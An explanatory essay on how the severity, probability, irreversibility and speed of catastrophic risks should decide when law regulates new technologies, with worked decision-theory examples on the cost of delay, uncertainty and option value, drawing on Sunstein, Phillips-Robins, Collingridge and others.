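# How the severity of catastrophic risk should set the urgency of legal response to technology

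## The question and the terms it needs

Legal systems usually deal with the dangers of a technology after someone has been hurt. Courts award damages, prosecutors bring charges, and legislatures pass statutes to prevent the same harm from happening again. Lawyers and policy scholars disagree about whether the law should act before anyone is hurt when a technology could kill millions of people or end the human species.

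A regulator might hear from one group of experts that a new technology could kill millions of people, and from another that it almost certainly will not. Nobody has died yet. She could propose nothing, a total ban, or safety limits, and she could do it this year or wait until the experts have narrowed their disagreement. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, describes a policymaker in a similar position and observes that a common response is to ignore the problem. He lists several explanations: people tend to dismiss small probabilities and events they have never lived through, those who pay for protection capture only part of its benefit, and voters seldom reward a politician for averting a disaster decades away. Such neglect differs from a reasoned decision to wait, which has serious defenders.

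A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills at least tens of millions of people or does comparable damage. Phillips-Robins uses this death toll as his threshold. Other legal scholars use the term more loosely, for terrorist attacks, nuclear power plant accidents and extreme weather. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Phillips-Robins treats the two together because policies that reduce one will generally reduce the other. That is reasonable for his purpose of improving how US federal agencies analyse regulations. It fits the question of timing less well, because courts and legislatures would still exist to learn from a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, but not from extinction.

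Reactive law responds after harm has occurred, mainly through courts, liability and later statutes. Andrews writes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts often work reactively, and that legislators and administrators also often require evidence of harm before they act. Anticipatory law imposes duties or limits before the harm it addresses has occurred, such as a licence, a test before sale or a duty to report. The two overlap a little in practice, because a company that fears a lawsuit may take more care beforehand.

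Urgency means how soon a legal response must begin, and strictness means how much it demands. Much of the argument over early law becomes confused when people treat the two as one. Phillips-Robins proposes an executive order under which each relevant US agency would send the White House's regulatory office an annual plan on catastrophic and existential risks. The plan would give expert estimates of how likely and how large the threats are, state how uncertain those estimates are, and propose ways to reduce the danger. This duty restricts no technology, yet there is a case for starting it at once because it produces information that any later rule would need. Phillips-Robins supports it while rejecting the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious danger. A ban can sometimes wait. Even if a device would kill everyone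 on Earth, legislators need not prohibit it this session if no laboratory will be able to build it for another twenty years.

How long legislators can wait depends on lead time, the time between the decision to legislate and the law's effect on conduct. If the lead time is four years and the danger is at least fifteen years away, they can wait about eleven years. If the danger could arrive in four years, they can't wait at all. The calculation is easy here because the example supplies the dates, which the regulator whose experts disagree does not have.

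### Severity, probability, irreversibility and speed of onset

The word "catastrophic" tends to carry four separate claims at once, and they bear on timing in different ways.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. For example, Phillips-Robins cites a then-current estimate of 22 million deaths from Covid-19. That figure measures how severe one pandemic was but doesn't show how likely the next one is.

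Probability needs its own evidence, as a comparison in the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* shows. The 1986 meltdown at the Chernobyl nuclear plant killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and its radiation is projected to cause about 4,000 further early deaths from cancer. Respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. On these figures, three Chernobyls in 2010 would have killed fewer people than American coal did. The reactor accident was severe and rare, while coal caused deaths every year with near certainty. Neither comes close to the threshold for a catastrophic risk. For dangers that persist, the useful measure is often the hazard rate, the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year adds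 up to a little under 10 percent over a decade.

Harm is irreversible when society cannot get back to where it was. Death is always irreversible for the person who dies, so the term here refers to harm to something larger, such as an ecosystem, a population or a civilisation. The extinction of a species is a clear example. By contrast, regulators cleaned up car exhaust after people had put millions of dirty cars on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this kind of delayed response as a success only if nature is forgiving, meaning that the systems under strain do not suddenly collapse or pass a point of no return.

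Speed of onset is the time between the first sign of trouble and the full harm. Chesterman, in *Move Fast and Break Things*, illustrates the regulation of high-speed trading with the "flash crash" of 2010, when a trillion dollars of value vanished from the New York Stock Exchange and then mostly reappeared. The crash happened far too fast for any court or legislature to respond, but most of the loss was reversible. Climate change has a slow onset, and its effects are hard to undo.

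Severity alone therefore does not determine when legislators should act. A severe danger that builds slowly, and does visible but limited damage along the way, may leave enough time for reactive law to work. Reactive law has the most difficulty when the harm is severe, irreversible and fast, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Probability affects how much to spend on preventing it. A regulator warned of a catastrophe has reason to ask experts separately about its severity, reversibility, speed and probability, and may find that experts who disagree about one agree about the rest.

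### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two ideas dominate discussion of when to regulate new technology. The first, the pacing problem, is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University whose work on the subject other scholars often cite, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he described the problem as arising when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The later definition adds to the comparison of speeds a claim that people go unprotected in the meantime, which may be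 true of some technologies and false of others.

Part of the gap comes from the technology. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, writes in The Bridge (2018) that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in about two decades. The rest comes from legal institutions, which have slow procedures and often write rules around the technology or the science of the day. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a US federal appeals court remarked in 2001 that the conduct it was judging was some six years old, which seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. The US Clean Air Act shows the difficulty of writing rules around current science. In 1990 Congress tied a series of increasingly onerous duties to the ozone standard then in force. The Environmental Protection Agency revised that standard in 1997, and extensive litigation followed. In a fast-moving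 field, then, a late statute misses the harm, but an early one may soon be out of date.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

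Early designs keep changing, and many of a technology's effects appear only once people have deployed it at scale and arranged their work and habits around it. Deployment also creates firms, workers and customers with an interest in keeping the technology, as well as technical dependence as other systems come to rely on it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. Over time, therefore, knowledge of a technology's effects tends to grow while control over it tends to shrink. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes in control not only legal authority but also technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support, any of which a government may lack even with full legal authority.

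The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. The same article points out that a new technology can carry a familiar danger. Regulators may know little about a novel industrial process and still understand the pollutants it emits, because the chemistry has not changed. They know less when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Legislators therefore cannot use the dilemma to determine a specific date for acting.

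The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are separate obstacles, though people often mention them together and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, treats the first as compounding the second. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would have solved the pacing problem but still would not know what to put in the statute. With perfect foresight, it would know what to enact, but might do so too late if its procedure took ten years.

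Both ideas describe a problem of timing, and a person can accept both without knowing whether it is worse to legislate too early or too late. A law that comes too early can burden a harmless technology or entrench the wrong rule, while one that comes too late leaves people exposed to a harm it might have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data on general-purpose AI as an "evidence dilemma". To choose, a legislator needs to estimate how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

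The conclusions people have drawn from the same gap support this reading. Marchant uses the pacing problem to argue for soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. He says governments often enact binding law before there is enough agreement and understanding, but concedes that about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he and a colleague examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that they deliver. Thierer writes that advocates of innovation will see a "pacing benefit" in law's slowness and thinks them broadly right, while accepting that some technologies could do enough harm to call for oversight. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could still correct, and his remedies included keeping several technical options open and making systems less sensitive to error. According to Genus and Stirling,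 writers who cite his dilemma often leave these remedies out.

Existential risk changes one part of Collingridge's argument. When he calls late control "costly and slow", he assumes that it is still possible. If the consequence that finally becomes apparent is extinction, it is too late for control. That leaves only early control, when the regulator may still have no good idea which rule would prevent the disaster.

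### Three answers

One answer is that severe risk calls for early law. Its supporters argue that the usual sequence, in which law follows evidence of harm, fails when the first harm may leave no chance to respond or when society could not bear it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks), applies similar reasoning. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harm is severe. It also acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and it defers some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities. The paper concerns safety measures in general and does not argue for any statute, but legislators face the same trade-off. Early law can range from a reporting duty to a prohibition.

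Others hold that law should follow demonstrated harm, even where the feared harm is severe. They doubt that legislators can forecast a technology well enough to write a good rule for it, and they expect bad rules to outlast the fears that produced them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends this kind of restraint and favors relying on general law, such as tort and contract, which judges extend case by case. According to a commentary in Lawfare, doing nothing may be the best option, but any new regulation should be limited in duration. Waiting for demonstrated harm is far less dangerous if a catastrophic technology would first cause smaller harms from which courts could learn.

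The remaining answer is adaptive regulation, in which legislators act early but the rules are revised on a schedule or automatically as evidence arrives. It may use a trigger, a condition fixed in advance, such as a test result or an incident, that brings a legal duty into force. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes such arrangements that companies and governments were developing, some of which require specific safety measures once new evidence of a risk appears. It suggests only that they may reduce the dilemma. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast a society should scale up a risky technology, supports an adjustable limit because slower growth leaves time to learn whether the technology is dangerous and to build protections such as legal rules or vaccines. But laws can become entrenched, as technologies can, when people come to depend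 on them. Someone still has to loosen the limit when the evidence is reassuring and tighten it when it is not, over those people's objections.

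## What decision theory says about severe harm and delay

When legislators postpone a law, people stay exposed for longer to the danger it would reduce. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to weigh the expected harm from that exposure against the disadvantages of acting early.

### The expected cost of waiting

Suppose a law would lower the hazard rate of a catastrophe by r, and the catastrophe would cost L. Each year without the law then costs society r × L in expectation, that is, on average over the possible outcomes. A delay of T years costs:

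r × L × T

Waiting also has benefits. Society saves the law's yearly cost, c, for T years, and legislators may learn something that leads them to write a better law or drop the idea. If V is the value of that learning, they should act now when:

r × L × T > (c × T) + V

A hypothetical law costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, delaying the law by a year adds $50 billion in expected losses and saves $10 billion, so waiting makes sense only if a year of study is worth more than $40 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the same delay adds $0.5 billion in expected losses and still saves $10 billion, so the law is not worth passing unless the risk grows or the law becomes cheaper. Ignoring the value of study, the law is worth passing if the catastrophe would cost more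 than $20 trillion.

These sums are plausible for such dangers. At $10 million a life, a $100 trillion loss equals ten million deaths, before counting property damage. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, whose "minimum estimate" for human extinction is $600 trillion. With that figure, a year's delay would cost $300 billion.

Severity makes a law more urgent only if the law can reduce the risk, because the formula multiplies L by r. No law can stop a supervolcano from erupting, so r is zero and delaying a law meant to prevent eruptions does no harm, however many people an eruption would kill. (A law requiring food stockpiles could still reduce the loss, and the calculation would then use the loss avoided.) A law on technology can also fail to reduce the risk if developers move to another country, inspectors can't detect violations, or nobody knows which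 design is safer. Legislators who hear that a technology could kill everyone have learned about L, but they still need to estimate r for the particular law they are considering.

The formula also assumes that an equally good law will be available next year, which the entrenchment Collingridge described gives reason to doubt. If firms build their business around the technology during a year of waiting, and the law they will then accept cuts the yearly risk by only 0.04 points, society loses a further $10 billion in every later year, based on the $100 trillion figure.

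From 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, encouraged US agencies to think about delay in roughly these terms. It told them to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, and warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that agencies will often manage the calculation. To work out the costs of delay, they would need the same missing information that makes delay attractive.

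### When the work has to start

So far the danger has been present from the beginning. When it lies in the future, legislators have to allow for lead time, and for errors in their forecasts of both the danger and the lead time:

latest starting date = date the danger begins − lead time − margin for error

A less severe danger can be more urgent than a worse one. Suppose a danger will begin in 2050 and only a treaty with its own inspectors could control it. If the treaty would take 18 years to have any effect and the margin is six years, governments have to start in 2026. Suppose also that a worse danger, one that could end the human species, will begin in 2070, and that a single agency could control it with a rule that takes three years to write and enforce. With a margin of seven years, work on that rule can wait until 2060.

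Severity still affects when the law should start, because a larger potential loss justifies a larger margin of safety. In the $100 trillion example, starting a year too early wastes $10 billion, while starting a year too late costs $50 billion in expected harm. Ignoring what they might learn by waiting, legislators should want the law in force from the first year in which the chance that the danger has begun exceeds 10/50, or 20 percent. If the loss is $600 trillion, that threshold drops to about 3 percent. When forecasts of a technology's arrival are spread over several decades, the lower threshold can make the starting date many years earlier.

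Posner made a looser version of this argument in *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He expected the danger from science and technology to be greater in several decades than when he wrote, and found "modest comfort" in this because it left time to prepare. "But we must begin," he added. Among other things, he wanted more lawyers and judges to become comfortable with scientific questions, as antitrust lawyers have with economics. Changing a profession like that takes a long time, so it is as good a candidate for an early start as the annual risk plans that Phillips-Robins proposes.

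### Choosing when nobody knows the probability

The regulator with two disagreeing groups of experts will object that she doesn't know r. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately argued that some uncertainty cannot be expressed in numbers. Under what is now called deep or Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Keynes's examples included the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention.

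Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, points out that experts may agree that a probability lies between 1 and 5 percent without being able to narrow it further. He calls this bounded uncertainty and suggests that regulators respond with breakeven analysis, which means working out what value an uncertain quantity must have for a law's benefits to equal its cost. The law in the example above breaks even against a $100 trillion loss if it cuts the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points. If experts agree only that the cut would be between 0.02 and 0.5 points, the law is worth its cost anywhere in that range, and they need not settle their disagreement first. If the range starts at zero, breakeven analysis cannot show whether the law is worth its cost.

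For those harder cases, some theorists propose maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, you would follow maximin by taking the second gamble. Gardiner limits the rule to the conditions under which John Rawls thought it plausible: people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

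Sunstein (2005) built a legal principle on this foundation in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*. After sharply criticising broader kinds of precaution, he proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks with no assignable probability. Regulators facing such risks might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) added a political reason: officials may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and the benefits arrive in the distant future. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes several versions of the principle. The mildest only requires regulators to take unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one has them buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with the size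 of the margin depending on its price, and the strongest is maximin.

By 2024 Sunstein had attached more conditions to maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cost too much. The last condition matters because a society that spends heavily to eliminate each of twenty potential catastrophes of unknown probability may have nothing left for a lesser but still terrible danger that has a 90 percent chance of happening. He also notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers considered good cases for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples. This is a reason for caution in applying the rule to a technology whose benefits are still hard to see.

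Maximin is also a weak guide to timing. Phillips-Robins observes that no policy against pandemics removes the possibility of the worst pandemic, so the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. The same problem arises in deciding whether to act now or next year. If a law would halve the risk of extinction, extinction is still the worst outcome with or without it, so a strict follower of maximin has no reason to prefer this year to next. The rule helps with timing only where early action would remove the possibility of the worst outcome, which few laws can do.

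Farber prefers a rule that also takes account of the best case. Under α-maxmin, the decision-maker scores each option by a weighted average:

score = (α × worst case) + ((1 − α) × best case)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much she fears the worst compared with how much she hopes for the best. Suppose a technology could bring a gain of $10 trillion or a loss of $100 trillion if allowed, and neither if banned. She should ban it if α is above roughly 0.09. If the possible gain is instead $300 trillion, she should ban it only if α is above 0.75. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) concludes that the rule supports a highly precautionary approach to climate change and a less precautionary one to nanotechnology.

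An obvious objection is that α functions much like a probability but has no evidence behind it. Farber answers that conflict between models is itself informative. When two models of a danger have completely different implications, we probably do not understand the process, and the truth may lie outside both. He thinks it reasonable to dislike that position and to give something up to avoid it. This fairly describes a regulator's position when her experts flatly disagree, though she must still choose α by judgement.

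### The case for using numbers anyway

Phillips-Robins rejects the idea of deep uncertainty in policy. He begins with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman that people act as if they had assigned probabilities, even if they deny it. New Yorkers who insist that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow still take the subway to work, which they would not do if they thought an attack was at all likely.

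He extends this with the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however events turn out. For example, a woman pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if a disaster happens this year, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. She has spent $120 and will collect $100 either way. Her prices imply a 60 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of no disaster, which cannot both be right. To avoid such losses, she has to keep the probabilities her bets imply consistent with the rules of probability theory, which requires keeping track of them.

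Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker, unlike a bettor, cannot refuse to bet, because doing nothing is also a policy and its results depend on the same unknown facts. He writes that "reality will make a book against" her if she chooses wrongly.

His reply is right that waiting a year exposes people to a year's risk whether or not anyone has estimated it. The step from there to the Dutch book is weaker, because a Dutch book loses in every possible outcome, while a policymaker who waits loses only in some. More importantly, the argument gives a regulator a reason to estimate the probability of catastrophe but doesn't help her find the right estimate. One official may put it at 10 percent and another at 0.001 percent. If each is consistent, neither is open to a Dutch book, yet their estimates of the expected harm from delay will differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

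Sunstein makes a related point with his two Labradors. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' choices about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He asks how anyone could know whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent. Phillips-Robins responds to such doubts by arguing that policymakers should make better estimates, since the instincts behind the precautionary principle suffer from the same biases as guesses about probability.

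Sunstein and Phillips-Robins differ less in practice than in theory. Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that regulators can usually give at least a range. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to start with quantified cost-benefit analysis but not to rely on it alone. Where the result depends on a small and uncertain chance of an enormous loss, he would also require a convincing explanation, in words, of how the catastrophe could happen and why the rule would help. For timing, a range combined with breakeven analysis seems the best of these methods. It lets regulators put a price on delay, as Phillips-Robins wants, without claiming to know more than the experts do.

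### Fat tails

Even with a good estimate of r, L poses a difficulty because catastrophes come in many sizes. Extremes are very rare in a normal distribution, such as that of people's heights, but much more common in a fat-tailed one. Phillips-Robins gives the example of US share prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent. If prices had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been around 16 percent. Deaths from pandemics are also fat-tailed, so the few worst pandemics account for most of the deaths.

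For climate change, the shape of the tail is unknown. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees. There is little chance of exceeding six degrees if the distribution is normal, but if it is fat-tailed, the chance of exceeding ten degrees is more than 1 percent.

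The economist Martin Weitzman concluded from this that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. He called this result the dismal theorem. In a simplified version, suppose a $1 trillion loss has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and each time the loss grows tenfold its chance falls by half. The $1 trillion loss adds $1 billion to the expected total, the $10 trillion loss adds $5 billion, and the $100 trillion loss adds $25 billion. The additions keep growing, so the total has no limit. If the chance instead fell to a hundredth each time, the additions would shrink and the total would level off at about $1.1 billion. In Weitzman's theorem, the harm also grows because economists usually assume that each further dollar lost hurts more as people get poorer. With a fat enough tail, society should then give up nearly all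 its income to remove the danger.

Phillips-Robins objects that no loss can be infinite, since extinction sets a limit and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But analysts have to choose where to set the limit, and the expected loss depends on their choice. In the simplified example, capping losses at $100 trillion gives an expected loss of $31 billion, and capping them at $1,000 trillion gives $156 billion. He concludes that analysts should include the tail and treat the resulting number as an indication of direction.

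William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, takes a more moderate position on the same kind of danger. In a passage that Farber quotes, he compares each year of emissions to another spin of a roulette wheel and recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid the game. The premium should cover even undiscovered tipping points. A premium is finite, so a buyer can weigh it against other uses of the money, though Nordhaus admits that its proper size is hard to determine.

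The moderate reading is more useful to a legislator. If the expected loss were infinite, every law that reduced the risk by any amount would be infinitely urgent, and she could not rank them. The moderate reading still implies that someone who estimates the harm from delay using the typical pandemic, or the most likely amount of warming, will underestimate it, perhaps by a great deal.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

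A critic may object that if large losses can dominate the calculation, anyone can justify any law by describing a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Posner discussed a real case in which some scientists had suggested a tiny chance that a particle accelerator would create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, it seems that regulators should have banned accelerators based on that suggestion.

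The objection has little force if survival is valued at Posner's own figure of $600 trillion. A one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction is then worth $600,000, and a law costing $10 billion a year would have to cut the yearly risk by about 1 in 60,000 to break even. The objection becomes serious when survival is valued far more highly, as it is by those who count all the people who might live in the future. If survival is worth a million times as much, the same one-in-a-billion cut is worth $600 billion.

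Fanaticism is also hard to reject on principle. Phillips-Robins asks the reader to compare saving one life for certain with a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone would take the gamble. Phillips-Robins then repeats the trade, each time lowering the chance slightly and raising the number of lives enormously. Each step looks like an improvement, but after enough steps the chance of saving anyone is almost zero. Anyone who refuses the last gamble has to say which step was the mistake.

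His solution is to examine where such probabilities come from. Regulators know roughly, from experience, how much a policy usually achieves. The less precise a new estimate is, the less it should change their view. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. On some models the expected value even falls as the claimed benefit rises, because the claim loses credibility faster than the stakes grow. This reasoning will not stop every fanatical argument, but it gives legislators a defensible reason to ignore a disaster that someone has described without any supporting evidence.

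It also exposes a weak point in some legal arguments that rest on severity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have an international legal obligation to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. It acknowledges that scientists do not agree on the probability, and bases its argument on the size of the harm and a general agreement that the risk is above zero. The same reasoning would have applied to the strangelet risk, which was also above zero. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the estimates of some AI researchers, which are far too high for the small-probability objection to apply, and also showed that regulation would reduce the risk.

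### The dangers of precaution

Preventing one catastrophe may make another more likely. Research on new pathogens could help stop the next pandemic or start it, and missile defence could make a nuclear war less deadly or help provoke one. Phillips-Robins, following Sunstein, argues that the precautionary principle cannot guide the choice in such cases because neither option is clearly the cautious one.

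The cost-of-delay formula can account for this if r stands for the net change in risk. Suppose a limit on AI would cut the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, but would also slow medical research and so raise the yearly risk of an equally bad pandemic by 0.03 points. The net cut is 0.02 points, so a year's delay costs $20 billion, not the $50 billion implied by the AI risk alone. If the pandemic risk rose by 0.06 points instead, the limit would do more harm than good and delaying it would be a benefit. Losses that are not catastrophic belong in c. For example, Sunstein cites the argument that aggressive regulation of genetically modified food could deny cheap nutrition to people in extreme deprivation.

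This objection defeats a one-sided precautionary principle. A critic of a particular law still has to name the danger the law would create and roughly estimate its size, as the law's supporters must for the danger it would prevent. The objection is also stronger against stricter laws, because a ban on a technology gives up whatever protection the technology would have brought, while a duty to report accidents gives up very little. Despite his objections, Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions.

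### Whether the costs of delay multiply

Under the formula r × L × T, two years of delay cost twice as much as one. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that the cost often grows faster than that. They draw on the study of complex systems, such as financial markets or power grids, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread. In such systems, they argue, the costs of postponing regulation are "often multiplicative", while the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive". If so, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action.

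Kolt and colleagues mainly draw a comparison with pandemics, where their claim is easy to check. Suppose that damage stands at $1 million and doubles every week, and that restrictions costing $10 million a week would stop it. Ten weeks of restrictions would cost $100 million, while ten weeks of waiting would let the damage grow to just over $1 billion. They suggest that something similar could happen if a fault in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure spread to other systems, whereas requiring extra safeguards after worrying interim test results would cost a roughly fixed amount. They provide no model or figures for AI, and they limit the analogy to risks likely to spread quickly and exponentially.

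That limit excludes many catastrophes. Suppose a single disastrous accident would cause a $100 trillion loss, its yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent, and a law would halve that risk. A four-year delay then has an expected cost of $200 billion, four times the cost of a one-year delay. The costs do multiply if the risk is growing. If it starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year, the same four-year delay costs about $750 billion. So the claim depends on whether the number of dangerous systems, or the connections between them, is growing exponentially during the delay, and on whether the law would slow that growth or reduce the harm it does.

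Losses from early regulation can also compound rather than simply add up. If the benefits of a technology double every two years, a rule that delays it by two years halves those benefits at every later date until the growth levels off. A safeguard that costs a developer a fixed sum has no such effect. Kolt and colleagues' contrast is therefore most convincing for cheap, targeted measures against a fast-spreading danger, and least convincing for a broad restriction on a technology whose benefits are also growing fast.

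They add that the case for strong intervention may weaken with time, even as regulators learn more. Closing a border can keep a disease out in the first weeks. Once the disease is everywhere, the closure is as disruptive as before but prevents almost no infections, so a government that didn't close the border in time no longer has a reason to.

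## Models of when to legislate while learning about a danger

The cost-of-delay formula treated V, the value of what legislators learn by waiting, as given. Several economists have modelled the learning itself, but their advice conflicts, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

### A law as an investment

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment. Lawmakers spend resources now in return for benefits over many years. They are unsure how large the benefits will be, they cannot recover those resources if the law proves useless, and they can choose when to act. An investor in this position may do better to wait, even if the project looks profitable today, because they might learn that it is a bad one before spending the money. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice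 open until more is known "option value".

Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise the conditions that favour waiting to legislate: the cost of making the law cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law will be more valuable later, and its short-term benefits are small.

Suppose a law would cost $10 billion to set up, none of which could be recovered. There is a 50 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the law would prevent $30 billion of damage, including $2 billion in the first year. If the technology is harmless, the law achieves nothing. A study will settle the question in a year. A legislature that acts now gains $5 billion on average, which is half of $30 billion minus the $10 billion cost. If it waits, it will pass the law only if the technology proves harmful. It would then gain $18 billion,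 which is the remaining $28 billion of preventable damage minus the $10 billion cost, so waiting gains $9 billion on average. Passing the law today is therefore better than never passing it, but waiting for the study is better by $4 billion on average.

The advantage of waiting depends on how much of the $10 billion the legislature could recover by repealing the law. If it could recover $8 billion, acting now and waiting would be equally good. If it could recover more, acting now would be better.

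A chance of irreversible harm during the year of study can also reverse the result. Suppose a harmful technology might cause a $100 trillion catastrophe before the study ends, and the law would prevent it. If the chance of this is above 1 in 12,500, the expected loss from waiting exceeds $4 billion and the legislature should act now. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is 1 in 125.

Parisi and his colleagues also consider laws that produce information once in force, which is a reason to pass them sooner. A duty to report accidents is an example.

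Fagan and Khan build their own model for a crisis that grows more likely over time. In its simplest version, each year of postponement saves a year's interest on the cost of the law but risks letting the crisis arrive first. Lawmakers should act once the yearly chance of a crisis reaches:

(interest rate × cost of the law) ÷ (value of having the law in a crisis − cost of the law)

If the interest rate is 5 percent and a law costs $10 billion but would be worth $1 trillion in a crisis, the threshold hazard rate is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If the law would be worth $100 trillion, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. A more severe crisis therefore justifies acting at a lower hazard rate, and so earlier if the danger is growing steadily.

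The best date to legislate is earlier still if people take precautions that make the law more effective. For example, households that expect a sea wall soon may repair their homes and stay behind it, while those that expect it to come too late may move away. Fagan and Khan assume here that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing. That is doubtful for a company that profits from a dangerous technology. Such a company might respond to an announced law by rushing to release its product before the law takes effect.

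### Option value on both sides

In the investment model, lawmakers can undo everything except their spending on the law. But a dangerous technology may be just as hard to undo. If legislators wait, they can still pass a better law or none, but the technology may become entrenched in the meantime, as Collingridge warned. Restricting the technology early leaves people free to decide later whether to adopt it, though they go without its benefits until then.

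Both sides of the debate can therefore appeal to option value, so it is more useful to compare how hard the harm and the law's effects would be to reverse. A temporary licensing rule for the designs of deadly viruses preserves more options than waiting does, because a legislature can let the rule expire but nobody can recall a design once thousands of people have copied it. The balance is different for a ban that would break up an industry and scatter its skilled workers to prevent a harm that regulators could later clean up.

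### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Their example is AI chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

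In this model, society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster is evidence that there will never be one. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage, and should speed up only when society is fairly certain that the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that the faster a technology improves, the more slowly society should usually adopt it. They assume that the damage from a disaster is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, so a technology that improves quickly also quickly becomes more dangerous. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

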